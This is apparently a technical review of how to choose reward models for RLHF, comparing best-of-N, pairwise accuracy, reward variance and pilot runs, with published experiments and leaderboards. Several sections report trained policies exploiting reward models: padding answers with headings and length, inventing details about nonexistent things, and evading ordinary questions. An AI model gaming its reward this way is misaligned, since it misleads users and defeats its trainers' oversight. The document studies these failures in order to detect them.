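| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16 mark | Mark after PPO |
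|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| None (starting policy) | | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

Best-of-16 and PPO rank the six reward models in the same order, except that two neighbours swap places. The rank correlation, calculated from these averages, is 0.94. Only six of the 720 possible orders agree this well or better, so chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. A developer who chose by best-of-16 would have picked the reward model that gave the best policy, which scored 0.333 against an average of 0.190.

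The result is encouraging but less solid than 0.94 suggests. Two reward models are far ahead on both measures, and much of the agreement comes from that gap. The three Skywork models differ by only 0.0033 on best-of-16, so their order means little. Ma and colleagues give confidence intervals for pairwise accuracy, but these don't measure the uncertainty in the best-of-16 or PPO scores.

The rank correlation also varies by subject: 0.94 for arts and entertainment, 0.89 for society and culture, and 0.49 for lifestyle. On lifestyle questions, Skywork V2 3B fell from third place on best-of-16 to last after PPO, while Skywork V2 8B rose from fourth to second. The policy trained with Skywork V2 8B scored 0.361 on lifestyle but only 0.043 and 0.022 on the other two subjects. When scores vary that much, a second run might well change the order.

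The judge preferred the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the answers in those pairs were easy to tell apart. A language model had written one answer in each pair to cover the user's points and the other to avoid them, and human raters gave the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on that criterion. Sixteen attempts by a very small model at the same question will usually be much harder to tell apart.

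The policy was a Qwen model, and none of the six reward models was built on one. Malik and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for poor PPO results, yet two of the reward models more than doubled the policy's score, so a mismatch evidently doesn't rule out a large gain. It may also distort the comparison less when every reward model has it.

### When the true standard is another reward model

Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judgement and compared others of very different sizes against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with reward models of equal size that differed only in the quality of their training labels.

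They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each with a different share of the preference labels flipped at random. The flips overlap, so a training set with 10% of its labels flipped and one with 25% flipped disagree on 15% of the labels. They also used Llama-3-instruct-8B as the starting policy, and optimised it by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 pairs from only ten sets of optimised policies.

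To compare the results across standards with different scales, they calculated

normalised drop ratio = (J(substitute) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start))

Here J is a policy's average mark by the true standard. J(substitute) is the mark of the policy optimised with the substitute, J(true) is the mark of the policy optimised with the true standard, and J(start) is the mark of the starting policy. If these are 4.1, 5.0 and 2.0, the ratio is (4.1 − 2.0)/(5.0 − 2.0), or 0.7. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means the substitute did as well as the true standard, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means optimisation made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues use the ratio to estimate what they call policy regret, the loss from optimising for the wrong reward.

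They then tested how well a substitute's pairwise accuracy predicted the ratio. They measured accuracy on the answer pairs in RewardBench, a public benchmark, and evaluated the policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts.

| Agreement between pairwise accuracy and the outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary correlation (Pearson) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
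| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row is the closest to a developer's decision. For each true standard, the score is 1 divided by the rank of the most accurate substitute's policy among the nine, so second place scores 0.5. Choosing a substitute at random would average 0.31, so accuracy helps with both methods, but the most accurate substitute is often not the best one.

Accuracy predicts the best-of-N outcome better than it predicts the PPO outcome, which Wen and colleagues attribute to best-of-N being a more local and stable form of optimisation. The difference also shows that best-of-N and PPO didn't rank the 90 pairs identically, since identical rankings would have given accuracy the same rank correlation with both. The size of the disagreement is harder to infer. If accuracy correlates 0.75 with one outcome and 0.64 with the other, the correlation between the two outcomes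 could be anything from about zero to 0.99.

The experiment also leaves out some of the difficulties of choosing between real reward models. Random label flips make a reward model less reliable without biasing it toward long answers or confident mistakes. And since every reward model and the policy come from the same base model, the experiment can't show what happens when they come from different ones.

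### Does best-of-N predict RL better than pairwise accuracy?

If pairwise accuracy predicted RL results as well as best-of-N does, a developer could label a few pairs per prompt and skip the larger pools. Three of the experiments allow a comparison of the two measures, and each supports a different conclusion.

Wen and colleagues found that best-of-5 and accuracy predicted PPO results about equally well. They prepared five answers to each prompt and calculated several measures of each reward model from the same answers. The rank correlation with the PPO outcome was 0.670 for best-of-5, 0.671 for accuracy over the five answers, and 0.642 for accuracy over only two answers per prompt. These differences mean little given the stated uncertainties of about 0.02 to 0.05. However, best-of-5 reaches a KL divergence of at most 0.8 nats, while PPO without a penalty can go much further, so the result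 doesn't show whether a larger N would have predicted PPO results better than accuracy did.

The experiment by Frick and colleagues favoured accuracy. They took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer at a random rank became the rejected one, with the same random ranks used for all nine. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, people cast 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified Llama models.

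The nine trained models differed moderately. The best scored 1216 on the site's scale and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The starting policy scored 1178, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Five of the trained models scored higher and four slightly lower, but those four were well within that interval.

A reward model's accuracy at picking which of two answers people preferred was the best predictor of these scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by the categories of prompts in which it was weakest, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Their best-of-K measures (K is the same as N) predicted the scores less well.

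The authors offer two explanations. First, the best-of-K tests counted correct answers to benchmark questions, and people don't always vote for the correct answer. Second, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, so the policy being trained has less opportunity to find and exploit errors in the reward model. They suggest that best-of-K measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation, and list their use of DPO instead of PPO as a limitation.

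The first explanation accounts for only part of the result. On the correctness questions alone, where every measure used the same answers and the same checks, average accuracy still predicted the votes better than the best-of-K measures did. But with only nine models, this difference could easily be due to chance. The correlation between average accuracy on these questions and the vote scores, calculated from the paper's rounded scores, is about 0.6. It falls to about 0.3 without the top model, Athene-RM-70B.

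The experiment could also have tested another best-of-N measure, the best-of-16 lift on the training prompts. In each training pair, the preferred answer is a best-of-16 pick and the rejected one comes from a random place in the ranking, so the average difference in quality between them is roughly that lift. If people had judged a sample of those picks against random answers, the team could have compared the lift with the final votes. The best-of-K results instead came from other prompts and other policies, with answer keys as the judge.

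In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 predicted the PPO results much better than pairwise accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.37. A developer shortlisting models by pairwise accuracy would have dropped InternLM2 1.8B first, because its accuracy of 54.4% was by far the lowest of the six. Yet it came second on both best-of-16 and PPO.

Ma and colleagues and Frick and colleagues found different measures to be the better predictor, but in both cases it was the one with conditions closer to those of the final test. For Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 used the policy's own answers and the final judge, while the accuracy test used answers written by Gemini 3 Flash, a far stronger model. For Frick and colleagues, the accuracy test used votes from the same website that supplied the final verdict, while best-of-K used answer keys. Where Wen and colleagues calculated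 both measures from the same answers and with the same standard, they tied. Matching the prompts, answers and judge to the planned RL run therefore seems more important than the choice between pairwise accuracy and best-of-N, although three experiments are few to generalise from.

### Does a larger lift mean a larger gain from RL?

Even when best-of-N ranks reward models correctly, it can greatly overestimate how much the better one will improve the trained policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-N with PPO for a 9-billion-parameter policy, using average scores on four benchmarks of maths, science and programming. Increasing the reward model from 9 billion to 32 billion parameters improved the PPO-trained policy, but by much less than the best-of-N results suggested.

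The gains from PPO were modest. With the smaller reward model and four answers per training prompt, the policy's average score over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3. The policy gained about 3 points each on MATH and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but lost slightly on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The comparison is not exact, because N means different things in the two methods. In best-of-N, it is the number of answers the reward model chooses from when the system is in use. In PPO, it is the number of answers per prompt that the policy learns from during training, and the trained policy then gives a single answer. There is no reason to expect 16 answers to add the same amount in both cases. Hou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that policy training could be improved. They also found that most of the improvement came early in training, after which more data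 added little even though the reward kept rising. Differences between reward models could therefore shrink if several of them bring the policy to about the same level before progress stalls.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the change from RL was larger than the best-of-16 lift for some reward models and negative for others. The two leading reward models had lifts of 0.090 and 0.083, and PPO with them raised the policy's mark by 0.197 and 0.192. The other four had smaller lifts, of 0.043 to 0.054, and the results of PPO with them ranged from a gain of 0.029 to a loss of 0.060.

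A positive lift did not guarantee that PPO would help. In all 18 combinations of reward model and subject, the best-of-16 picks scored higher than the starting policy, but in seven of them the policy scored lower after PPO. The runs had no KL penalty, which may have made them more fragile than usual. Still, a developer who started training whenever the lift was positive would have gone ahead with all six reward models, and two of them would have made her policy worse on average.

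### Has anyone tested the complete procedure?

A complete test would use one developer's prompts and policy throughout. A trusted judge would grade each reward model's best-of-N picks. The developer would run RL with each reward model on similar prompts, and the judge would then grade the trained policies. The experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Experiment | Reward models | Same policy for best-of-N and training | Same test prompts for both | Same judge for both | Training |
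|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Yes | In part | In part | PPO |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a reward model | PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | No | No | No | DPO |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a language model | PPO |
| Hou and colleagues | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, automatic checks | PPO |

Ma and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their questions came from real users, the training data came from the same source, and the same judge scored both the best-of-16 picks and the trained policies. But they set out to validate a benchmark, so they compared the best-of-16 and PPO results separately with pairwise accuracy and didn't use best-of-16 to forecast PPO. The agreement between best-of-16 and PPO can be seen only because they published all the scores. The policy was also hundreds of times smaller than many models in use and started with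 very low scores, so a reward model had much more room to improve it than it would have with a capable policy.

A more convincing test would need more reward models. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the correlation between best-of-N and RL results from zero, a study needs about 10 reward models if the true correlation is 0.8, and about 20 if it is 0.6. The models should be about as close in quality as those a developer would consider, because a few deliberately broken ones can produce a high correlation on their own. Each model would also need several RL runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

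## What does best-of-N miss, and which extra checks catch it?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, and only for answers that the starting policy writes often enough to appear in a pool. RL also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, and it can lead the policy to answers that no pool contained. Two reward models with the same lift can therefore produce very different policies. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but with two of them the policy's true quality soon fell during PPO. The same 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers in both tests, on the same 500 prompts, so a change of judge or prompts can't explain the difference.

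### The gaps between scores

A policy-gradient method changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the policy's average. Suppose the judge gives four answers 9, 7, 5 and 2. Reward model P scores them 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while reward model Q scores them 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Both rank the answers as the judge does, so both match the perfect selector at every N, but Q changes the policy only one-fiftieth as much as P.

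Reward variance measures these gaps. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the policy's answers to one prompt. It is 1.25 for P and 0.0005 for Q. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves three theorems about how reward variance affects training.

By Theorem 1, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so training can't speed up soon.

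Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow and some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all others, so training quickly raises that answer's probability, however badly the model ranks the rest.

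Best-of-N would lead to the opposite conclusion. According to a proposition in the same paper, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because it picks the best answer from any sample. Its normalised lift is 100% even when it scores all the answers almost the same.

By Theorem 3, the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. For example, a reward model might give a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to all others. A policy that sometimes writes the excellent answer learns fast, but one that practically never does gets the same low score almost every time, so it learns slowly. Best-of-N on the developer's own policy would catch the second case, because the lift would be close to zero. It would miss the problem if the reward model ranked the other answers correctly but by tiny margins.

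Theorems 2 and 3 assume that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, but a language model's answers all share the same parameters. All three theorems are also about speed. In the joint-normal case, the spread of the scores didn't affect the comparison between reward models because the policies were compared at equal KL. If a developer could train every policy to the same KL, choosing a reward model with small gaps would mainly lose her time, but if she had a fixed number of training steps, she would end up with a worse policy.

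### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the training prompts had answers from the policy itself instead of from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

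| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy on the policy's answers | Place by true gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 6th |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 5th |

The places in the last column follow from the paper's rank correlations. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The best predictor, at 0.94, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on answers from both the policy and other models.

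These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the other five in exactly the same order, and best-of-N would probably have ranked them in much the same order too. Its clear mistake would have been to put the squeezed reward model first, when it came fifth.

The true reward had a variance of only 0.256. For the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

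High variance does not guarantee a large rise in true reward either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the policy, as expected from Theorem 3.

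### Checking the gaps on one's own pools

A developer who has scored her pools can calculate the reward variance without further sampling or judging. She first has to put the reward models on one scale, for instance by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all answers to all prompts. The average variance within prompts is then the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For example, a reward model with a total variance of 4 and an average within-prompt variance of 2.4 has a normalised variance of 0.6. The remaining 40% comes from differences between prompts, which don't help RL choose between two answers to the same prompt.

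This step removes any constant factor, which was the only difference between P and Q. A developer can also compensate for such a factor by adjusting the learning rate and the KL penalty. A reward model whose gaps stay small after normalisation is harder to correct. Multiplying its scores by a large number would raise the variance but also magnify the noise in the gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such scaling left the trends unchanged.

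Large gaps between a reward model's scores can also be noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that four leading reward models gave different scores to answers of equal quality. Treating similar scores as equal improved every model's average on two measures, which were how well it separated good answers from bad and how well it avoided separating equally good ones.

Noise in a reward model's scores does not raise their covariance with the judge's marks. To compute the covariance for each prompt, the developer subtracts the average score from each answer's score and the average mark from its mark, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over the pool. In the notation of the joint-normal case, the result is r × s × σ, so a wider spread of scores raises it only to the extent that the scores agree with the judge. The covariance is 2.9 for P and 0.06 for Q. To a first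 approximation, it is also proportional to the true gain from a small policy-gradient step.

### Scoring errors that do little harm

Best-of-N counts every failure to pick the best answer as a loss, but some reward model errors can help RL. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that mediocre answers can stall training. A common mediocre answer with an above-average score gains probability faster than a rare excellent one, and the policy can then stay near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can prevent this.

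A reward model that only separates excellent answers from the rest may look poor in best-of-N when N is small. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (10 marks) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (5 marks) 60% of the time and a useless one (0 marks) 35% of the time. At N = 4, an accurate reward model has a lift of 2.35. One that scores excellent answers highly but gives mediocre and useless ones the same low score has a lift of only 0.93, because most samples of four contain no excellent answer. At N = 64, when nearly every sample contains one, the lifts are 6.31 and 6.24. If a reward model does badly at small N but catches up at large N, the developer should look at the answers it scores low before dropping it.

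Shang and colleagues used their theory to design versions of pairwise accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better with the results of RLHF than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak, so these versions can only supplement a test of the policy's own answers.

### Exploits too rare for the pool

If the policy writes a certain type of bad answer once in 10,000 tries, a pool of 64 answers contains one with probability 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. If the reward model scores this type above everything else, best-of-64 picks it whenever it appears. Even if each such pick lowered the lift by five marks, the average lift at N = 64 would fall by only about 0.03. The developer would need a pool of about 6,900 answers for an even chance of seeing one.

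RL can make the same answer common with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-N needs. A policy that gave it half the time and otherwise answered as before would be only 3.9 nats away, not much further than best-of-64 at 3.2. A policy that always gave it would be 9.2 nats away (ln 10,000). A KL penalty helps only if the exploit's advantage in score is small. With β = 0.05, the penalty for 9.2 nats is 0.46 points, so if the exploit scores more than that above the other answers, the ideal RL policy gives it more than half the time.

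Real training may still take a long time to find the exploit. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect for a limited period, even if training uses the exact gradient over all possible answers. This is because each answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. But the guaranteed period grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. If the reward model's error is as large as the scale allows, and the policy may differ on up to 5% of its probability from one trained with the ideal reward, making the exploit a thousand times rarer roughly doubles the period.

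Reinforcing common answers can also make a related rare answer more likely. If the policy learns from ordinary answers that a few headings raise the score, it becomes more likely to write an answer made almost entirely of headings, even before it has sampled one. A rare exploit is therefore more dangerous when it exaggerates a feature that the reward model already scores highly in common answers.

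The easiest check is to read the highest-scoring answers from all the pools together. With 400 prompts and 64 answers to each, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt should appear two or three times among the 25,600 answers. It barely changes the average score, but it should rank near the top when answers are sorted by how far they score above their prompt's average. It also helps to read pairs of answers that get similar marks from the judge but very different scores from the reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences within 228 such pairs. Structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of external resources and disclaimers appeared mainly in the answers that the reward models had overrated.

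The developer can also look for exploits deliberately. She might take good answers and replace the facts with false ones, repeat paragraphs, or have a strong language model write something impressive but useless. Any bad answer that outscores the best in the pool shows a weakness, but RL may never find it, because the policy may be extremely unlikely to write anything similar. The probability the policy assigns to the answer is a rough guide to the risk. An answer with a negative log-probability of 10 nats deserves more attention than one at 500.

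Editing one feature at a time gives a more precise result. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote eight rules that each remove one feature, such as formatting or disclaimers, and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. An evaluator can then compare how much each edit changes the reward model's score and the judge's mark. If deleting the headings lowers the score by half a standard deviation but leaves the mark unchanged, training rewards the policy for adding headings that don't help the reader.

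### Using a much larger N

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, extended best-of-N to N = 1,024, or about 5.9 nats. They used the 500 maths problems in MATH500 and two policies, and compared 14 openly available reward models. For each, they fitted one curve to the reward model's score as N increased and another to the true reward, such as the share of correct answers. From the curves they calculated

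γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve

Suppose the true-reward curve is d × (1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the reward model's curve, on the same scale, is d × (1 − 0.05d). The areas under them up to N = 1,024 are 2.00 and 2.72, so γ is 0.72 / 2.00, or 0.36. A γ of zero would mean the reward model's score had risen exactly as much as true quality.

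Kim and colleagues ran PPO with ten of the reward models for one policy and nine for the other. The degree of over-optimisation, γ, accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the PPO results. It also correlated closely with the best-of-64 results, but that is less surprising because γ is calculated from the same kind of best-of-N picks. A reward model with a small lift has a small area under its true-reward curve, which by itself tends to make γ large.

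At this size the test required more than 500,000 scores per reward model, and a pool of 1,024 responses would still contain the 1-in-10,000 exploit only about 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for benchmarks that needed less computation and would predict γ. The benchmarks that predicted γ best were not the ones that predicted PPO results best. One design with an r² of about 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another design's r² for PPO exceeded 0.83. They advise using γ to monitor an evaluation, not as a target for designing one.

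They also compared two ways to score a reward model on several right and wrong answers. The strict one, which gave credit only if every right answer outscored every wrong one, correlated strongly with best-of-N results but less well with PPO results. They suggest PPO depends more on a stable training signal than on a perfect ranking, which fits the findings on reward variance.

### Answers the policy has yet to learn

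Increasing N only adds answers from the starting policy, so best-of-N can still miss problems that develop during reinforcement learning. Wang, Du and colleagues optimised policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, using both best-of-N with up to 256 answers and 600 steps of RLOO. They measured true quality with two larger reward models. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting explained none of the excess of the reward model's score over true quality in best-of-N or at step 100 of RLOO, but it explained 35% at step 600. The Qwen policy trained against a Llama reward model changed most in length, with its answers growing from 218 to 847 tokens.

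The policies also learned worse habits than excessive formatting. The team asked them about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. After training against the Qwen reward model, policies invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against a Llama reward model invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. One of these, a Qwen policy, left 67% unanswered, up from 10% before training, and another, a Llama policy, left 98% unanswered, up from 21%.

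A simple test before RL could have revealed the first problem. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. But the ordinary prompts seldom included unanswerable questions, so a developer would have had to add some. The Llama reward model neither favored nor penalized evasive answers from the starting Qwen policy. It scored evasive answers higher, by 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations, only after RL.

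Answers from a policy already trained with RL can therefore reveal exploits that the first pools can't. A developer who has such a policy from an earlier project can add its answers to the test with little extra work. However, most of the exploits in them will be ones that worked on the reward model used to train that policy. For example, a policy that had learned to invent details would be a poor source of evasive answers.

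### How soon does the forecast go out of date?

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how long predictions from the current policy's answers remain useful. They started with six policies, each trained for 600 steps of RL. They made eight versions of the reward model that scored headings, list markers, closing summaries and resource lists higher or lower than an unaltered control. They used 16 answers to each of 200 prompts to predict the effect of switching to each version, and fixed the predictions before starting any of the 54 runs.

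The prediction was a covariance like the one described above. To predict the number of headings, for example, they calculated the covariance between the number of headings in an answer and the change in its score. For true quality, they used the gold reward instead of the number of headings. The unknown constant that turns a covariance into an amount of change is the same for every version, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

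Two of the eight versions led to runaway length, and the team excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in behaviour whose forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for gold reward and 0.94 for the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward.

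By step 200, the ranking by that gap had reversed under both RLOO and GRPO, a related training method. Three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order, so the forecast doesn't always fail by then. Exploratory analysis linked the reversal to differences in how far the policies had moved. After lowering the score for a feature, the team recalculated the covariance at a checkpoint and found that the incentive had grown or changed sign.

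The experiment tested covariances, not best-of-N lifts, but both come from the same kind of sample and go out of date for the same reason. Thirty steps of 64 prompts, with 8 answers per prompt, use 15,360 answers. A ranking based on the first pools may be reliable for about that long and then need checking again.

### Repeating the test during a pilot run

The natural check is a short RL run that saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the developer samples new pools of answers from the updated policy, scores them with all the remaining candidate reward models and has the judge mark them. She should use the normalised lift, because RL often makes answers more alike, which reduces the gain that even a perfect selector could achieve.

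| Change since the start of the pilot | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Score and judge's mark both rise, and the lift stays positive | The reward model can still improve the policy |
| Score rises but the judge's mark doesn't | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Judge's mark has risen, but the normalised lift is near zero | The reward model has little more to teach this policy |
| The lift is negative | Further training will probably make the answers worse |

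A pilot RL run against only one candidate reward model is unfair to that candidate, because the answers from the run's checkpoints exploit that model's weaknesses and leave those of the other candidates unexplored. With two finalists, the developer should run a pilot against each and score both sets of answers with both reward models.

A pilot can also be too short. Wang, Du and colleagues calculated what share of the gain in the reward model's score came without a matching gain in true quality. In one run, this share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600, and true quality had stopped improving at about step 370. A 50-step pilot would have made that reward model look almost faultless. The developer can use the rise in the reward model's score to compare the pilot's length with that of the planned run, and should be cautious about any forecast far beyond the pilot's last checkpoint.

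Average rewards at a checkpoint can also miss disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for training. So *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which re-evaluates its policies every 300 steps, compares the whole distribution of rewards. In a pilot, the developer can do something similar by having the judge grade the top-scoring few per cent of answers separately.

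Some reward models write an explanation before they give a verdict, so the explanation can be checked too. A correct verdict with a bad explanation may depend on a cue, such as length, that stops working once the policy learns to produce it. *R-Align* (2026) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also checks the explanation. Across three benchmarks, accuracy correlated with RLHF results at 0.22 to 0.38, and the stricter score at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison included reward models that the project had trained to give better explanations, so the stricter score may predict RLHF results less well for reward models in general.

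### Why might the reward model's base matter?

Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a base model from outside the policy's lineage scored highest on best-of-16 but did worse after PPO. Nobody has established why, and the possible reasons require different checks.

These reward models may score the policy's answers closer together. Under Theorem 3, a reward model can suit one policy and not another, and best-of-16 wouldn't reveal the difference if the reward model ranked the answers correctly. Measuring the normalised reward variance on the policy's own answers would test this directly.

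Another possible explanation is that the reward models differed in how much they were trained on answers like the policy's. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers was the least accurate of the five on those answers and gave the smallest true gain. This can't be the whole explanation here, because a reward model that was already inaccurate on the policy's answers shouldn't have led on best-of-16. It would also have to lose accuracy faster than the others as the policy changed, which is plausible but untested. Measuring the best-of-N lift at checkpoints of a pilot run would show whether this happens.

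How easily a policy exploits a reward model might also depend on whether the two come from the same model family. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Llama policies and reward models in all four combinations, with three RL runs for each. They matched the reward models for accuracy and trained them on answers from three model families in equal shares. Reward models scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but sharing a family with the policy made no clear difference to exploitation. At 4 nats, the share of the score gain that true quality didn't match differed by 0.2 percentage points between same-family and cross-family pairs, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

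The amount of training data mattered far more than shared family in their best-of-64 tests. With 5,000 preference pairs, an average of 42% of the gain in score came without a matching gain in quality, but this fell to 17% with 80,000 pairs. Shared family never changed the percentage by more than 2.7 points. The models were small, and the equal shares of training answers removed any advantage from training on the policy's own style, so the result doesn't rule out a family effect in larger or less controlled projects.

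PPO's value model may also explain the gap. This model predicts the score that an unfinished answer will eventually receive, and developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. If the reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy, the copy might learn to predict the policy's scores more slowly. RLOO has no value model, so the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem. This too is conjecture, but a developer can test it by repeating a short PPO pilot with a value model copied from the policy's lineage. If the gap closes, the reward model didn't cause it, and she has no reason to exclude that reward model.

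## What do one's own prompts add to a public leaderboard?

A developer can't run all these checks on every reward model she could download, so she needs a shortlist. Public leaderboards are the obvious place to start, because they compare many reward models on the same prompts. But other people chose those prompts, and models other than hers generated the answers. A test on her own prompts is worth the work only if it could lead her to a different choice.

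### What the leaderboards score

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one, and the score is pairwise accuracy. Later benchmarks differ in where the prompts come from, how many answers each prompt has, and what makes an answer right. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts.

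| Leaderboard | Prompts | Answers to each prompt | Basis for the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985, many from existing tests | One good, one bad | Hand-checked labels |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865, about 70% from unpublished user chats | Usually one right, three wrong | Correctness, with a different check in each domain |
| RM-Bench | 1,327, from existing tests | Three right, three wrong | Correctness, by human or automatic check |
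| RMB | User chats that were already public | Two or more | A language model's preference |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038, from Chatbot Arena | Two, from different models | One user's vote |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555, from five existing tests | 32, all from one model | Automatic check |

Malik and colleagues divided RewardBench 2 into six domains: factuality, maths, safety, precise instructions, focus (whether the answer addresses the question) and ties. In the first five, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Questions in the ties domain have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six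 domains, so the 102 prompts on ties count for as much as the 495 on focus.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attractive style can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Each answer has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct short explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same text with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. The benchmark's "hard accuracy" covers only comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The leading reward model at the time was right in 70.1% of all comparisons but only 46.6% of the hard ones, where guessing would average 50%.

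Two more specialised benchmarks from 2026, *RMGAP* and *Personalized RewardBench*, test whether a reward model can find the answer that suits a particular request or user. Published rankings also go out of date. The top models listed in the RewardBench 2 paper include Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so a developer should look for newer results before making her shortlist.

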